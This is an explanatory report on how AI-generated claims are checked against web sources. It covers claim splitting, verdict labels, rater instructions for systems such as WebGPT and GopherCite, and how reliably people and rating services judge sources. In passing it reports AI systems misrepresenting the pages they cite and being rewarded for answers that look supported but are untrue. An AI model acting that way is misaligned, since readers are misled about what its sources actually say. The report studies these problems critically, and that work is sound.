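# Checking AI-generated claims when sources are outdated, in conflict or wrong

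## What does it mean to check an AI answer against its sources?

Many AI chatbots now search the web before they answer a question and put links to the pages they found beside their sentences. Checking such an answer means comparing each statement in it with documents that bear on it. In this report, a claim is one statement from an AI answer that can be true or false. A source is a document that somebody offers or finds as evidence about a claim. A checker is a person or program that looks at the evidence and gives a verdict on the claim. Some checkers are raters, people whom a company or research group pays or recruits to judge AI answers. Many others are language models.

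Most automated checkers break an answer into claims, search for documents about each claim (a step called retrieval), and judge the claim against what they find. According to *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026), most work on the accuracy of long answers still follows this pattern, which depends on noisy web search.

### Splitting an answer into claims

A long answer usually contains both correct and incorrect claims, and often a single sentence does too. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found that sentences in biographies written by ChatGPT contained an average of 4.4 separate pieces of information. About 40% of the sentences mixed pieces that Wikipedia supported with pieces that it didn't. Any single verdict on such a sentence would be partly wrong, so they instead judged "atomic facts", which are short statements that each contain one piece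 of information.

Suppose an AI gives this answer about an invented museum: "The Ostwick Museum, which opened in 1931, owns the oldest map of the county. Its director is Lena Varga, and it closes on Mondays." A program splits the answer into four claims, about the opening year, the map, the director and the Monday closing. The program must also replace "its" and "it" with the museum's name, because nobody can check "it closes on Mondays" without knowing what "it" refers to. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) lists this as a requirement for a good claim, along with two others: evidence could show the claim to be true or false, and the claim follows from the original sentence with nothing added.

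Splitting an answer into claims can go too far. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) describes how an earlier checker, SAFE, split one remark about Longwood House, a Napoleonic museum, into four overlapping claims, including that Longwood House is a place. Such padding can distort the final score because each claim counts. Song and colleagues built their own checker, VeriScore, in response. It skips opinions, advice and fiction and keeps statements about events and states in the real world.

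### Finding evidence and reaching a verdict

If an AI answer has citations, it can be checked against the sources it cites. For *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that pairs each sentence of an AI research report with the link that follows it, fetches the page, and uses a language model to compare the sentence with the page. The program treats a link at the end of a passage as the citation for all the uncited sentences before it. The presence of a link is weak evidence that a sentence is supported. When Min and colleagues examined the search-based chatbot Perplexity, 36.0% of its supported sentences had citations, and so did 37.6% of its unsupported ones.

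When a checker isn't given sources, it has to find its own documents. VeriScore uses the claim as a Google search query and works from the titles, snippets and links of up to ten results. *ElementCheck* (2026) explains that a later checker, FaStFact, uses longer pieces of each document because a snippet may leave out the sentence needed to check the claim.

The checker then decides each document's stance, which is whether it supports the claim, refutes it, or does not address it. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) gives an example of refutation. An AI answer described a Taylor series, a tool of calculus, as a finite sum, and cited a textbook page that covers the topic but defines the series as an infinite sum.

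A stance is one source's position on a claim, while a verdict is the overall judgment of that claim, usually labelled SUPPORT, REFUTE or NOT ENOUGH INFO, as in *Veri-R1* (2025). With a single source, the stance and the verdict are effectively the same. With ten search results, the checker needs a rule for combining ten stances into one verdict. VeriScore's original rule was fairly strict. It counted a claim as supported only if the results backed every part of it and none contradicted any part.

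Song and colleagues had people apply these definitions to 320 claims. They marked 176 as supported, 9 as contradicted and 135 as inconclusive. In 7 of the inconclusive cases the search results disagreed, and in the other 128 the search had found too little evidence. Because contradictions were so rare, Song and colleagues merged "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into a single label, "unsupported". This makes scoring easier, but only 16 of the 144 claims under the merged label, about 11%, had any evidence against them, so "unsupported" in VeriScore does not mean "false".

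Some newer designs keep more of the distinction. *SurveyWeave* (2026), a system that writes surveys of scientific literature, has its checking model label a claim "unsupported" only if an adequate reading of the sources found no support, and "unassessable" if sources are missing. *EAVer* (2026), a checker that groups related claims and reuses evidence between them, has only two labels, but one of its measures is the share of unsupported claims that a checker passes as supported. This differs from the false acceptance rate, the share of false claims that a checker passes, whenever some of the unsupported claims are true.

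### Support, reliability and truth

Three questions are easy to confuse when checking an AI answer: whether the source contains the claim, whether the source is reliable on this kind of matter, and whether the claim is true for the date in question.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives a reasonably exact test of whether a source supports a statement. A statement s is attributable to a passage P if an ordinary reader would agree to the sentence "According to P, s", with s read relative to a stated time. The time matters because "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" means different things in different years. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately don't judge whether s is factual, and they leave the quality of P to a separate measure. Min and colleagues' score similarly depends on a source that the user already trusts,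 and it assumes that the source doesn't contradict itself. They chose Wikipedia as close enough to meeting these conditions, but one of the 30 Perplexity errors they examined by hand was traced to a Wikipedia article that was inconsistent and wrong about a film producer's awards.

The museum example shows that a reliable source can support a false claim, and that a true claim can lack a source the checker can find. Suppose the museum's staff page, last edited in 2023, names Lena Varga as director, but she left in 2025. The page supports the claim that she is director, and a museum is usually a very good source on its own staff, but the claim is now false. Or suppose the museum's catalogue calls its map the oldest of the county, while a historian dates a map in another archive twenty years earlier. The catalogue supports the claim, but whether the claim is true depends on a dispute the catalogue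 doesn't mention. A generally reliable local newspaper might also give the opening year as 1931 because a reporter swapped the digits of 1913. The newspaper then supports a claim that is wrong. Finally, suppose the museum does close on Mondays, but the only notice is on its door. A web search finds nothing, so the checker marks the claim unsupported even though it is true.

Published checkers often use one label for all of this. Onweller and colleagues call their strictest test "Fact Check" and report that leading models reach 39% to 77% "factual accuracy". The test measures whether the cited page supports the sentence, and a page scores zero whether it contradicts the sentence or never mentions the matter. A sentence that matches Varga's outdated staff page would pass. Automated judges also mix up these questions. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, six language models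 judged whether cited pages were relevant. They disagreed most often about pages that were on topic but factually wrong, presumably because some considered accuracy when the question was only about topic.

An AI system's answers can be supported by their sources far more often than they are true. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, built GopherCite, a DeepMind system that backs each answer with a word-for-word quotation from a web page. They tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false answers. Raters found 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported by their quotations, but only 22.2% of the same answers were truthful and informative when judged against TruthfulQA's reference answers. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the slogan. Menick and colleagues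 point out that requiring a quotation encourages such answers, because pages with the slogan are easy to find, and a true answer has nothing to quote if no page denies that the drink makes wings grow. The figures don't carry over to ordinary use, because the questions were designed to mislead, but they show that a system can score well on support even when few of its answers are both truthful and informative.

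A source's reliability also varies separately from whether it supports the claim. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) scored 761,495 citations from ten AI models with web search and found that 30.6% misrepresented the cited page and 27.1% relied on an unsuitable kind of source, such as a personal blog for a medical question. Models that did well on one measure tended to do badly on the other. OpenAI's gpt-5 chose unsuitable sources in only 8.0% of citations but misrepresented its sources in 42.3%, while Anthropic's claude-haiku chose unsuitable sources in 30.1% and misrepresented them in 12.3%. A check of support alone would rank claude-haiku first of the ten and miss its unsuitable sources. However, Seo and colleagues judged suitability from the type of page and the subject of the question, which measures reliability only roughly and doesn't measure whether the page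 is true.

### The Pogba report

On 26 October 2020, news spread that the French footballer Paul Pogba had quit his national team over remarks by President Emmanuel Macron about Islamist terrorism. Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, use this claim as an example of the conflicting evidence a checker can find. A Google search returned a page from the Iranian outlet Mehr News Agency that supports the claim and a BBC page that refutes it.

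The Mehr page clearly supports the claim and the BBC page clearly contradicts it, so a checker that retrieved only one of them would pass or reject the claim depending on which page it found. Closer reading doesn't help a checker that has both, because the pages disagree about what happened. Ge and colleagues therefore consider how reliable each source is. They treat the BBC as highly credible and note that Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news outlets, flags Mehr as untrustworthy.

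There is also good evidence that the story was false. Pogba called the reports "100% unfounded" the same day, according to Al Arabiya's *Pogba denies UK tabloid report about quitting France team over Macron comments* (2020), and his club, Manchester United, backed him in *United back Pogba over unfounded reports* (2020). A player's own word is about the best evidence of whether he has quit. The Indian fact-checking site Alt News traced the story from 195Sports and other Middle Eastern outlets to the British tabloid The Sun, and then to Indian news channels. The Sun said it had reported a story already on a sports website, and that the Mirror and Mail Online had run it too. Anyone who checked the claim before Pogba's denial could have found several supporting pages, at least some of which had copied others.

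The claim also has two parts, that Pogba quit and that Macron's remarks were the reason. If a player in this position retired some years later, the first part would become true and the second would stay false. A checker therefore needs to know how finely to split the claim and the date for which to judge it, called the as-of date.

### Where the verdicts go

The simplest use of verdicts is to compute a score for comparing models. Min and colleagues calculate the share of an answer's claims that the chosen source supports, then average it over many answers. ChatGPT scored 58.3% in 2023, and Perplexity scored 71.5%. OpenAI published a similar comparison on real ChatGPT conversations with web browsing, in which 4.5% of the claims from gpt-5-thinking were incorrect, compared with 12.7% for its older o3 model.

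Verdicts also help to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, each answer receives a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) gives the standard form, in which training looks for the model that maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β · KL

where r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to question x, KL measures how far the model has drifted from its starting version, and β sets the price of drifting.

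The reward can come indirectly from human judgments. A preference label records which of two answers a judge liked better. A second model, called a reward model, learns from many such labels to predict the judges' choices, and can then score answers that no judge has seen. GopherCite's reward model learned from 33,242 rated pairs of answers. Like the raters, it received only the quotation the system had selected, not the full page around it.

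A checker can stand in for the raters. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, had a model write ten answers to each question, ran VeriScore on all of them, and made preference pairs from answers of similar length with the widest gap in their share of supported claims. They also tried the more direct route, in which the verdicts go straight into the reward:

R = F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · B

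T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number that VeriScore passes. B is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. λ and μ are weights. The last two terms are included because a model can raise the first by writing very little or by reciting facts unrelated to the question.

Suppose an answer has ten claims and eight of them pass, so the first term is 8/11, or about 0.73. If a ninth claim passes because an outdated page supports it, the first term rises to 9/11, or about 0.82, and the second term also rises, just as they would if the claim were true. How often that happens depends a good deal on the checker's rule for combining sources, especially whether one supporting page is enough. A true claim that no search result supports adds nothing to F and is penalized as much as a false claim that VeriScore catches.

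## What have raters been told to do about the quality of a source?

Raters who compare a claim with a web page often form an opinion of the page as well. Research groups have told them to ignore that opinion, record it separately, or count it towards a single verdict. The raters were people in 2021 and 2022 and often language models by 2026, but research groups still had to choose among these three instructions.

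### Ignoring the quality of the source

Rashkin and colleagues gave raters the clearest instruction to ignore the quality of a source. In their 2021 framework, Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), raters first read an AI answer without its source and say whether they understand all of it. If they do, they see the source and answer yes or no on whether it fully supports all the information in the answer. The instructions read "do not take into account whether the underlying source document is correct or trustworthy". They call this "clearly important" but leave it to "a separate task".

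Within those limits, raters had to be strict. In one practice example, an AI answer dates the opening of the New York subway to "late 1904". The source gives only the year, so the right rating is no. The instructions also tell raters to consider whether the source would agree with the interpretation, a test borrowed from the ethics handbook of NPR, the American public radio network. Under these rules, a rater would have to pass the claim that Paul Pogba quit the French team if the answer cited the Mehr News page, because that is what Mehr reported.

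Leaving reliability out of the support rating should make ratings more consistent, because sensible people differ about reliability. A rater can judge support from the answer and the page alone, but judging reliability also requires knowing something about the publisher, and perhaps about the subject. If two raters agree about support 90% of the time and, independently, about reliability 80% of the time, they agree on both only 72% of the time.

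Raters agreed fairly well under AIS. Five people judged each answer, and across four datasets any two of them gave the same rating for support 88% to 92% of the time. Two raters will often agree by chance if most answers pass, so Rashkin and colleagues also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. It ranged from 0.69 to 0.79. Agreement with two of the researchers, who rated 50 examples from each of two datasets, was lower, at 0.61 and 0.54. The researchers were generally stricter when the wording was vague.

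These figures don't show how much the split itself helped, because no comparison group also weighed the quality of the source. The raters also had a good deal of training. They wrote out reasons for their early ratings, which the researchers used to find common mistakes and revise the instructions. Rashkin and colleagues say that people instinctively judge quality as a whole, so raters needed several examples of what to ignore.

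If nobody runs the separate task, an AIS score contains no information about whether the sources are right. A system whose answers pass 90% of the time would score 90% whether its sources were wrong about none of those answers or about a third of them. Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge this, calling their check "necessary but not sufficient".

Leaving out the second task did little harm in Rashkin and colleagues' experiments. They took the sources from existing datasets, and for a task such as summarizing a news article, raters only need to check whether the summary matches the article. The omission matters much more for a chatbot that picks its own pages from the web. Rashkin and colleagues assume that a real system could select trustworthy sources, which leaves source quality to the retrieval step.

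### WebGPT's seven steps

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, gave raters a longer task. WebGPT was an OpenAI system, based on the language model GPT-3, that searched the web, saved quotations from the pages it read, and wrote an answer that cited them. Raters compared two answers to the same question, usually one from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Each comparison took about ten minutes, and the full procedure had seven steps:

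1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or nobody should answer it.
2. Read the first answer along with the passages it cites.
3. Rate how far each source behind the answer can be trusted.
4. Mark each claim with its level of support and its relevance to the question.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the second answer.
6. Compare the answers for unsupported and irrelevant information, for the usefulness of information with different levels of support, and for coherence.
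7. Weigh everything up and give an overall preference, from "A much better" to "B much better".

Raters didn't have to do their own research, which Nakano and colleagues thought would be "difficult and subjective". They were to count a claim as supported if it was "either backed up by a reliable reference, or common knowledge". Unlike in AIS, a word-for-word match with an unreliable page wasn't enough, and a claim with no reference could pass if it was common knowledge. When judging which answer was better overall, raters were supposed to give unsupported information the most weight, ahead of whether the answer addressed the question.

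Nakano and colleagues argued that ratings are more accurate and more consistent when raters compare claims with references instead of trying to find out whether the claims are true. Many claims are technical or vague, and it is easier to write a clear procedure for the comparison. To measure agreement, the researchers completed about 100 comparisons themselves and gave the same ones to all the raters. Raters agreed with the researchers 74% of the time and with each other 73% of the time, counting a tie set against a preference as half an agreement. Two people choosing at random between two options would agree 50% of the time.

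The gap between the 73% agreement here and the 88% to 92% for AIS isn't good evidence that judging source quality caused the disagreement. It is much harder for raters to agree on which of two long answers they prefer than on a yes-or-no question about one page.

### What training kept from the ratings

For most of the project, raters had to complete every step in only 10% of comparisons. In the other 90%, everything except the overall preference was optional. The preference was also the only rating that Nakano and colleagues used in training, and they merged "much better" with "better". Their reward model learned to give each answer a score r, so that

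P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores two points more than B, the predicted chance that raters prefer A is about 88%. The formula has no separate term for the trustworthiness of sources. The reward model received the references along with the answer, so it could still learn that raters disliked certain sites, but only through their overall preferences. Suppose raters prefer a clear explanation based on a weak blog to a muddled one based on a university page. The training label records only that the first answer won, so the reward model learns to favour that answer, including its use of the blog.

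Nakano and colleagues also tried training the reward model to predict some of the other ratings. This didn't significantly improve its accuracy at predicting preferences, which is a fair reason to drop the extra ratings if the aim is to predict preferences. But this result doesn't show whether training on them would have taught WebGPT to choose better sources.

WebGPT seems to have learned only part of the instructions. It repeated fewer common misconceptions than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, which Nakano and colleagues attribute to a preference for reliable sources that came from the search engine's filtering and their own instructions. But it still sometimes quoted highly unreliable pages. Asked whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something and make a wish, it answered that you can make a wish come true "by the power of thought". The researchers suspect that such questions were too different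 from the ones in training. They also write that WebGPT "did not seem to take on much of this nuance" about rating sources, and warn that their procedure rewards a model for selecting references that raters find convincing.

For an evaluation comparing WebGPT with the highest-voted answers on Reddit, Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI removed WebGPT's citations and gave new raters a short instruction sheet. Raters were asked to use a search engine to fact-check any claim that wasn't obvious, and to accept an answer that had been accurate at any point in the last ten years. They had to decide for themselves which pages to believe. The researchers considered the results less meaningful than those from the full procedure, partly because checking facts without references often takes expertise, even with a search engine.

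### GopherCite and LaMDA

Raters for two other systems from the same period had more loosely worded instructions. Menick and colleagues asked GopherCite's raters whether an answer was "plausible" and whether the quotation "supported" it. GopherCite always quoted its sources word for word, so raters didn't have to check for invented quotations. But neither question was about whether the quoted page was reliable.

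Google's *LaMDA* (2022), on a family of chatbot models, defines groundedness as the extent to which a response contains claims that people can check "against a known source". It is unclear whether "known" means reputable or just identifiable. Of the four definitions from these years, only WebGPT's explicitly fails a claim because its source is unreliable.

### Two rubrics from 2026

*LongSearchEval* (Liu, Li and Tan, 2026) tested 16 models on 100 tasks that require long web searches. A language model divides each final answer into groups of related claims, opens only the pages cited for each group, and labels the group correct, incorrect or unverifiable. "Unverifiable" is only for groups whose cited pages wouldn't load. The checker has no fixed preference for official, primary or secondary sources. Source quality counts only if the task sets a condition, such as requiring official pages.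 For example, one model described a third-party mall-finder page as the "Official Directory" of an outlet centre, and the part of the system that traces mistakes classed this as a source quality error.

The best kind of source depends on the question, which is a good reason not to have a fixed preference. A shop's own website is the natural source for its opening hours but a poor one for whether its products are safe. However, the rule relies on the person asking to foresee which sources would be unsuitable, and hardly anyone who asks when a museum opened will specify that the answer mustn't come from a blog.

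The rule also relies on the checker to detect the condition. The checker writes a new list of hard requirements for every model's attempt at a task, and all 16 lists had the same number of requirements in only one of the 100 tasks. Some of this variation may come from splitting one requirement into two. But a demand for official sources could also appear in only some of the lists, in which case the same citation would pass for one model and fail for another.

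People who repeated the check agreed with the checker's label on 894 of 946 groups (94.5%), and two human reviewers agreed with each other on 160 of 172 (93.0%). Liu and colleagues therefore have good evidence that the checker applies the rule much as people would. But the reviewers, like the checker, worked from the task's requirements and the cited pages, so a group labelled "correct" can still be false if the cited page is wrong.

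Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DREAM*, score the source separately. DREAM is an Amazon system for grading the long reports that AI research agents write. It collects every web address a report cites, shortens each to its site (such as nature.com), and removes duplicates. A language model then scores each site's reputation from 1 to 10:

| Score | Typical sites |
|---|---|
| 9–10 | Government agencies, top academic institutions |
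| 7–8 | Established news organizations |
| 4–6 | General commercial sites |
| 1–3 | Social media, unverified blogs |

The authority score of a report t is the average over its sites, divided by ten:

DA_t = (1 / |D_t|) · Σ S_d / 10

D_t is the set of different sites the report cites, |D_t| is their number, and S_d is the score of site d. Each site counts once, however many claims depend on it. A report that cites a government agency (score 10) for one claim and a blog (score 2) for nineteen gets (1.0 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.6, and so does a report that cites the agency for nineteen claims and the blog for one. A page's age doesn't affect the score either, so a museum's outdated staff page scores the same as its newest page.

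DREAM separately measures whether cited pages support the claims and whether the claims are true according to a new web search. When Ben Avraham and colleagues changed the judging language model, the three research agents they tested still ranked in the same order on authority. This suggests that the authority score is fairly stable, but none of their five validation studies compares it with human judgments of the same sites.

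### The case for each design

None of these groups had raters judge the same answers under different instructions, so the evidence for each design is indirect. An AI answer about the invented Ostwick Museum might make two mistakes. It might say the museum opened in 1931, a year copied from a travel blog, when it opened in 1913. It might also rely on the outdated staff page and name Lena Varga as director.

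| Instructions | Wrong year, from the blog | Former director, from the staff page |
|---|---|---|
| AIS (Rashkin and colleagues) | Passes | Passes |
| WebGPT (Nakano and colleagues) | Fails if the rater distrusts the blog | Passes if the rater trusts the museum |
| LongSearchEval (Liu and colleagues) | Passes unless the task demands a better source | Passes unless the task sets a date that the page visibly fails |
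| DREAM (Ben Avraham and colleagues) | Passes on support, with a low authority score | Passes on support, probably with a decent authority score |

Rating source quality can catch the mistake on the blog but probably not the one on the staff page, because the museum is a good source with an outdated page. DREAM might still catch either mistake when it searches the web again.

Ben Avraham and colleagues tested what a score misses when it checks only whether citations support claims. They wrote 15 pairs of claims, one true and one plausible but false, and gave every claim a citation that agreed with it. They then replaced more and more of the true claims with false ones. The citation score from an earlier benchmark, DeepResearch Bench, stayed flat, which was almost inevitable because every false claim had a matching page. DREAM's factuality check, which searched beyond the citations, gave scores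 that fell roughly in proportion to the share of false claims. That result is more informative, but 15 pairs is a very small test.

Judging only whether a source supports a claim still makes sense when someone else has chosen the sources or will actually check their reliability. The ratings are also easy to reuse, because a researcher who later decides that a site is unreliable can remove the claims that depend on it without having the rest rated again.

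The argument for scoring sources separately is that good sources and true answers don't always go together. *WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) gave real users' questions to three models with web search. It measured the share of sources that Media Bias/Fact Check rates as highly credible, and used an automated checker to score how factual the answers were. On questions with a simple factual answer, a light version of Google's Gemini 3.1 had the best factuality score, 0.916, but the lowest share of credible sources, 63.2%. GPT-5.4 had the highest share of credible sources, 77.0%, and a factuality score of 0.896. Ranking the models by source quality would have put Gemini last even though its answers were the most factual, but three models can't establish a general pattern, and the ratings cover only Western outlets.

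DREAM's results also showed a difference between support and truth that a single combined score would have hidden. Of the three research agents, LangChain's had the best citation score, 15.9 out of 100, and the worst factuality score, 44.6. The agent from Smolagents scored 4.8 for citations and 58.2 for factuality.

Training usually needs one reward, so if raters give separate scores, somebody still has to decide how much a weak source should lower the reward for an otherwise good answer. An average score for the whole report is a poor basis for that decision because it doesn't show which claims depend on the weak source. Scoring each pair of claim and source would be more useful.

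A single verdict comes closest to telling readers whether to rely on the answer. It also lets a rater accept a fan site on the plot of a television episode but reject it on the dose of a drug, which a fixed score for the site wouldn't allow. But the verdict depends on how well the rater can judge which sources are reliable, and it doesn't show why an answer failed. The AI system needs to read more carefully if the page doesn't contain the claim, but search better if the page is untrustworthy.

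WebGPT's full procedure avoids much of this trade-off. Raters record how much they trust the source and how well it supports each claim before giving an overall preference. A developer who kept all three could train on the preference and still find out why an answer lost. The main drawback is that the procedure takes raters more time, which is presumably why OpenAI made most of the steps optional.

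## How well do people judge whether a source is reliable?

WebGPT's raters had to decide how much to trust each source behind an answer. Later studies collected similar judgments from non-experts, people rating sources in their own profession, and students with a background in European affairs. The researchers mostly compared these judgments with other opinions of the same sources, rather than checking whether the pages were right.

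### Non-experts and conflicting search results

Ge and colleagues built a dataset called CONFACT to study claims whose search results disagree. They started with 3,180 claims that fact-checkers had already found true or false. GPT-4 turned each claim into a yes-or-no question, and the researchers searched Google for the question and kept the top ten pages. GPT-4 then judged each page's stance in three ways (from the web address alone, from the text, and from the text with written reasoning), and the researchers took the majority verdict. For 611 claims, about 19%, at least one page supported the claim and at least one refuted it.

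Human annotators then reviewed pairs of pages that GPT-4 had judged to take opposite sides of a claim. Two people independently checked the stances in each pair, rated each source's credibility from 1 (least credible) to 5 (most credible), and recorded its type. A third settled disagreements. They confirmed a conflict for only 287 of the 611 claims, fewer than half of those where GPT-4 had found one.

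For these 287 claims, Ge and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.586. The formula is

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is how much the annotators disagreed, and D_e is how much they would have disagreed by chance. A value of 0.586 means they disagreed about 41% as much as they would have by chance. This falls short of the usual standards, though Ge and colleagues call it strong agreement. *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* (2026) cites a recommended threshold of 0.8 and a minimum of 0.67 for even tentative conclusions. Ge and colleagues don't say whether their figure covers stances, credibility ratings or both, so agreement on credibility alone could be lower.

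The credibility ratings depended heavily on the type of source:

| Type of source | Number rated | Reliable or very reliable | Neutral | Unreliable or very unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 147 | 95% | 5% | 1% |
| Academic | 115 | 74% | 16% | 10% |
| Non-profit | 207 | 69% | 29% | 2% |
| Mainstream news | 619 | 58% | 37% | 4% |
| Other | 248 | 47% | 38% | 15% |
| Social media | 90 | 17% | 52% | 31% |

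Annotators rated 95.8% of mainstream news sources as "credible or neutral", and Ge and colleagues conclude from this that the annotators overestimated the credibility of these sources. The breakdown by type gives almost the same share (592 of 619), but 231 of those 592 ratings were neutral, which may only mean that the annotator didn't know the outlet.

Ge and colleagues also compared the ratings with Media Bias/Fact Check, the website that flagged Mehr News. According to their paper, the site had flagged 30% of "misleading sources" as unreliable, and annotators classified "69.8% of these as trustworthy". This seems to mean that annotators trusted about seven in ten of the flagged sources, but the paper gives no counts, doesn't define "misleading", and in an appendix applies the 30% to mainstream news outlets instead. "Trustworthy" may also include neutral ratings, as it does elsewhere in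 that appendix.

If the natural reading is right, the website did poorly too, because it hadn't flagged the other 70% of the misleading sources. A checker that rejected only flagged outlets would have accepted most of the misleading ones.

CONFACT would allow a more direct test. Fact-checkers had already settled each claim, so one page in each pair took the correct side. The share of pairs in which annotators rated that page more credible would measure how accurately they judged credibility, without relying on outlet ratings.

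Ge and colleagues tested whether people could settle the claims themselves, but with only four language-technology researchers, who each judged 10 claims from a set of 20. Their accuracy was 49.45% without any information about the sources, 50.34% with descriptions from Media Bias/Fact Check, and 48.47% when AI-written descriptions filled the gaps. Ge and colleagues treat the small rise from 49.45% to 50.34% as a benefit, but with so few judgments it amounts to less than one answer. The participants often answered "unsure", so an accuracy near 50% doesn't mean that they were guessing.

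Knowing the source can also change how people judge the content. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, showed 505 people the same news comments with different labels saying who wrote them. Comments with faulty reasoning scored an average of 3.35 out of 5 for logical accuracy when labelled "written by human", but 2.40 with no label. Sound comments scored about the same either way. The labels were about human and AI authorship, so the effect may not carry over to news outlets. Still, it is a reason to have raters judge whether a page supports a claim before they see who published it.

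### People who know the subject

Experts might judge sources better, at least in their own field. For *EXPERTQA*, Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023) recruited 484 people across 32 fields who had formal education and at least three years' work experience in their field. Participants wrote questions from their work, then judged the answers given by AI systems of the time, such as GPT-4 and BingChat. They rated the website behind each claim as reliable, somewhat reliable or not reliable at all. The lowest rating was for a source they wouldn't trust for work in their profession.

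About 51% of medical claims had sources that the experts didn't rate as reliable. That figure includes sources rated "somewhat reliable", which the instructions described as often containing factual information, so it isn't the share that the experts rejected. When a claim had several sources, the instructions also let experts mark the evidence as reliable even if only some of the sources were, so a good journal could make up for a poor blog.

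The experts rated sources from Google searches significantly higher than sources from Sphere, a fixed collection of web pages. One source from Sphere, given as evidence for an answer about breast cancer, was a blog comment. Without any search, GPT-4 tended to cite plausible sites such as nih.gov for medical claims, but more than 60% of the time the page was about something else. Rating only the site would have missed this problem.

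Only one expert judged each answer, so the study doesn't show how often two doctors would agree about a source. Malaviya and colleagues checked answers to 60 questions in medicine and 60 in engineering, and agreed with more than 85% of the experts' ratings on most properties. But they were marking whether they agreed with an existing rating, which is easier than arriving at the same rating independently.

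In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) studied a University of Iceland AI service that answers questions about the European Union. They wanted to test it before Iceland's referendum on resuming membership talks, scheduled for August 2026. The service answered 287 questions twice, once from about 670 articles in its own archive and once from an open web search. The five reviewers, whom the researchers call domain experts, were social science students with a background in European affairs. They completed 551 evaluations of 449 answers and flagged 128 cited sources.

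Reviewers flagged at least one source in 65 of the 187 web-search answers (35%) and in 16 of the 262 answers from the archive (6%). Editors had already vetted the archive, so reviewers could flag its articles only as outdated, whereas they could flag web pages only as untrustworthy or irrelevant. The gap between 35% and 6% therefore doesn't measure how much more reliable the archive was. Reviewers also found that 48.5% of the archive answers addressed the question, compared with 91.5% of the web-search answers.

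Reviewers flagged 87 web sources as untrustworthy and 23 as irrelevant, together about 10% of the 1,088 citations in the web answers they reviewed. The share of answers with a flag was much higher because each answer cited nearly six sources on average. In the comments that came with 77 of the flags, the most common complaints were that the outlet was partisan (17), that the page was an opinion piece (16), and that the answer cited a second-hand report when a primary source existed (15). These complaints are good reasons to doubt a page, but they don't identify errors on it.

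Another reviewer might have flagged different sources. Only 82 of the 449 answers had more than one reviewer, and two reviewers both flagged a source in just six of them. Einarsson and colleagues say this is too little data to estimate the reliability of the flags, and they treat them as individual judgments. They also acknowledge that reviewers who study the EU may have views on it that affected which outlets they trusted. In a national survey, the public considered the most heavily flagged news outlets less politically independent. This gives the flags some outside support, although the survey measured the outlets' reputation and not their accuracy.

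Reviewers would have missed much of the problem if they had seen only the answers and not the sources. Web answers with a flagged source addressed the question about as often as the others (90% versus 93%), and the difference in how often they read well was not statistically significant. But reviewers considered 47% of them publishable with minor edits, compared with 81% of the others.

### What rating services measure

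Researchers often judge people's opinions of a source against a rating service, as Ge and colleagues did. But one such service, Media Bias/Fact Check, belongs to one man, Dave Van Zandt, who makes the final decisions and says he isn't a journalist. In *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research*, Ruiz Iglesias, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) quote the site's disclaimer that its method is "not a tested scientific method". They found the site in 372 of the 10,642 papers they collected, and none of the papers adequately described the ratings as one person's opinions.

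The site's credibility score also includes factors other than accuracy. Under its current rules, an outlet gets up to 4 points for factual reporting, up to 3 for lack of political bias, and up to 2 for web traffic, plus a bonus point if it has existed for ten years. It loses 1 or 2 points if its country has little press freedom. A score of 6 or more counts as high credibility, and 3 to 5 as medium. A new, little-read outlet with the best factual rating and a clear left or right bias gets 4 + 1 + 0 = 5, which is medium. A popular, politically neutral outlet whose reporting is only "mostly factual" can get 2 + 3 + 2 = 7, which is high. Iranian outlets such as Mehr lose 2 points because of their country, regardless of what they publish.

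NewsGuard employs journalists and editors to score news outlets out of 100. According to *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources* (2024), only 22 of the points depend on whether an outlet repeatedly publishes false content. Most of the rest are for practices such as correcting errors, avoiding deceptive headlines and disclosing who owns the site. In principle, an outlet could lose all 22 points and still score 78, above the 60 that NewsGuard treats as meeting basic standards.

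Despite these differences, the services broadly agree. In *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (2023), Lin, Lasser and colleagues compared six sets of ratings that together cover 11,520 websites. The correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match. *From alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts in communications* (2022) compared NewsGuard with a list compiled from nine other sources, including Media Bias/Fact Check. For the 1,677 sites on both, agreement on whether a site was untrustworthy was 0.84, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

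The agreement between the services is fairly good evidence that their ratings aren't arbitrary, and it weakens the case for ignoring Media Bias/Fact Check altogether. But the services could agree because they share assumptions about what a respectable outlet looks like, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that combining ratings wouldn't remove a bias common to all of them.

Raters who agree on the general ranking of outlets can still differ widely on a single outlet. On a scale from 0 to 1, the news site Common Dreams scored 0.75 with Media Bias/Fact Check and 0.03 with a group of professional fact-checkers. A checker that accepts only outlets scoring above 0.6 would accept the site using the first rating and reject it using the second.

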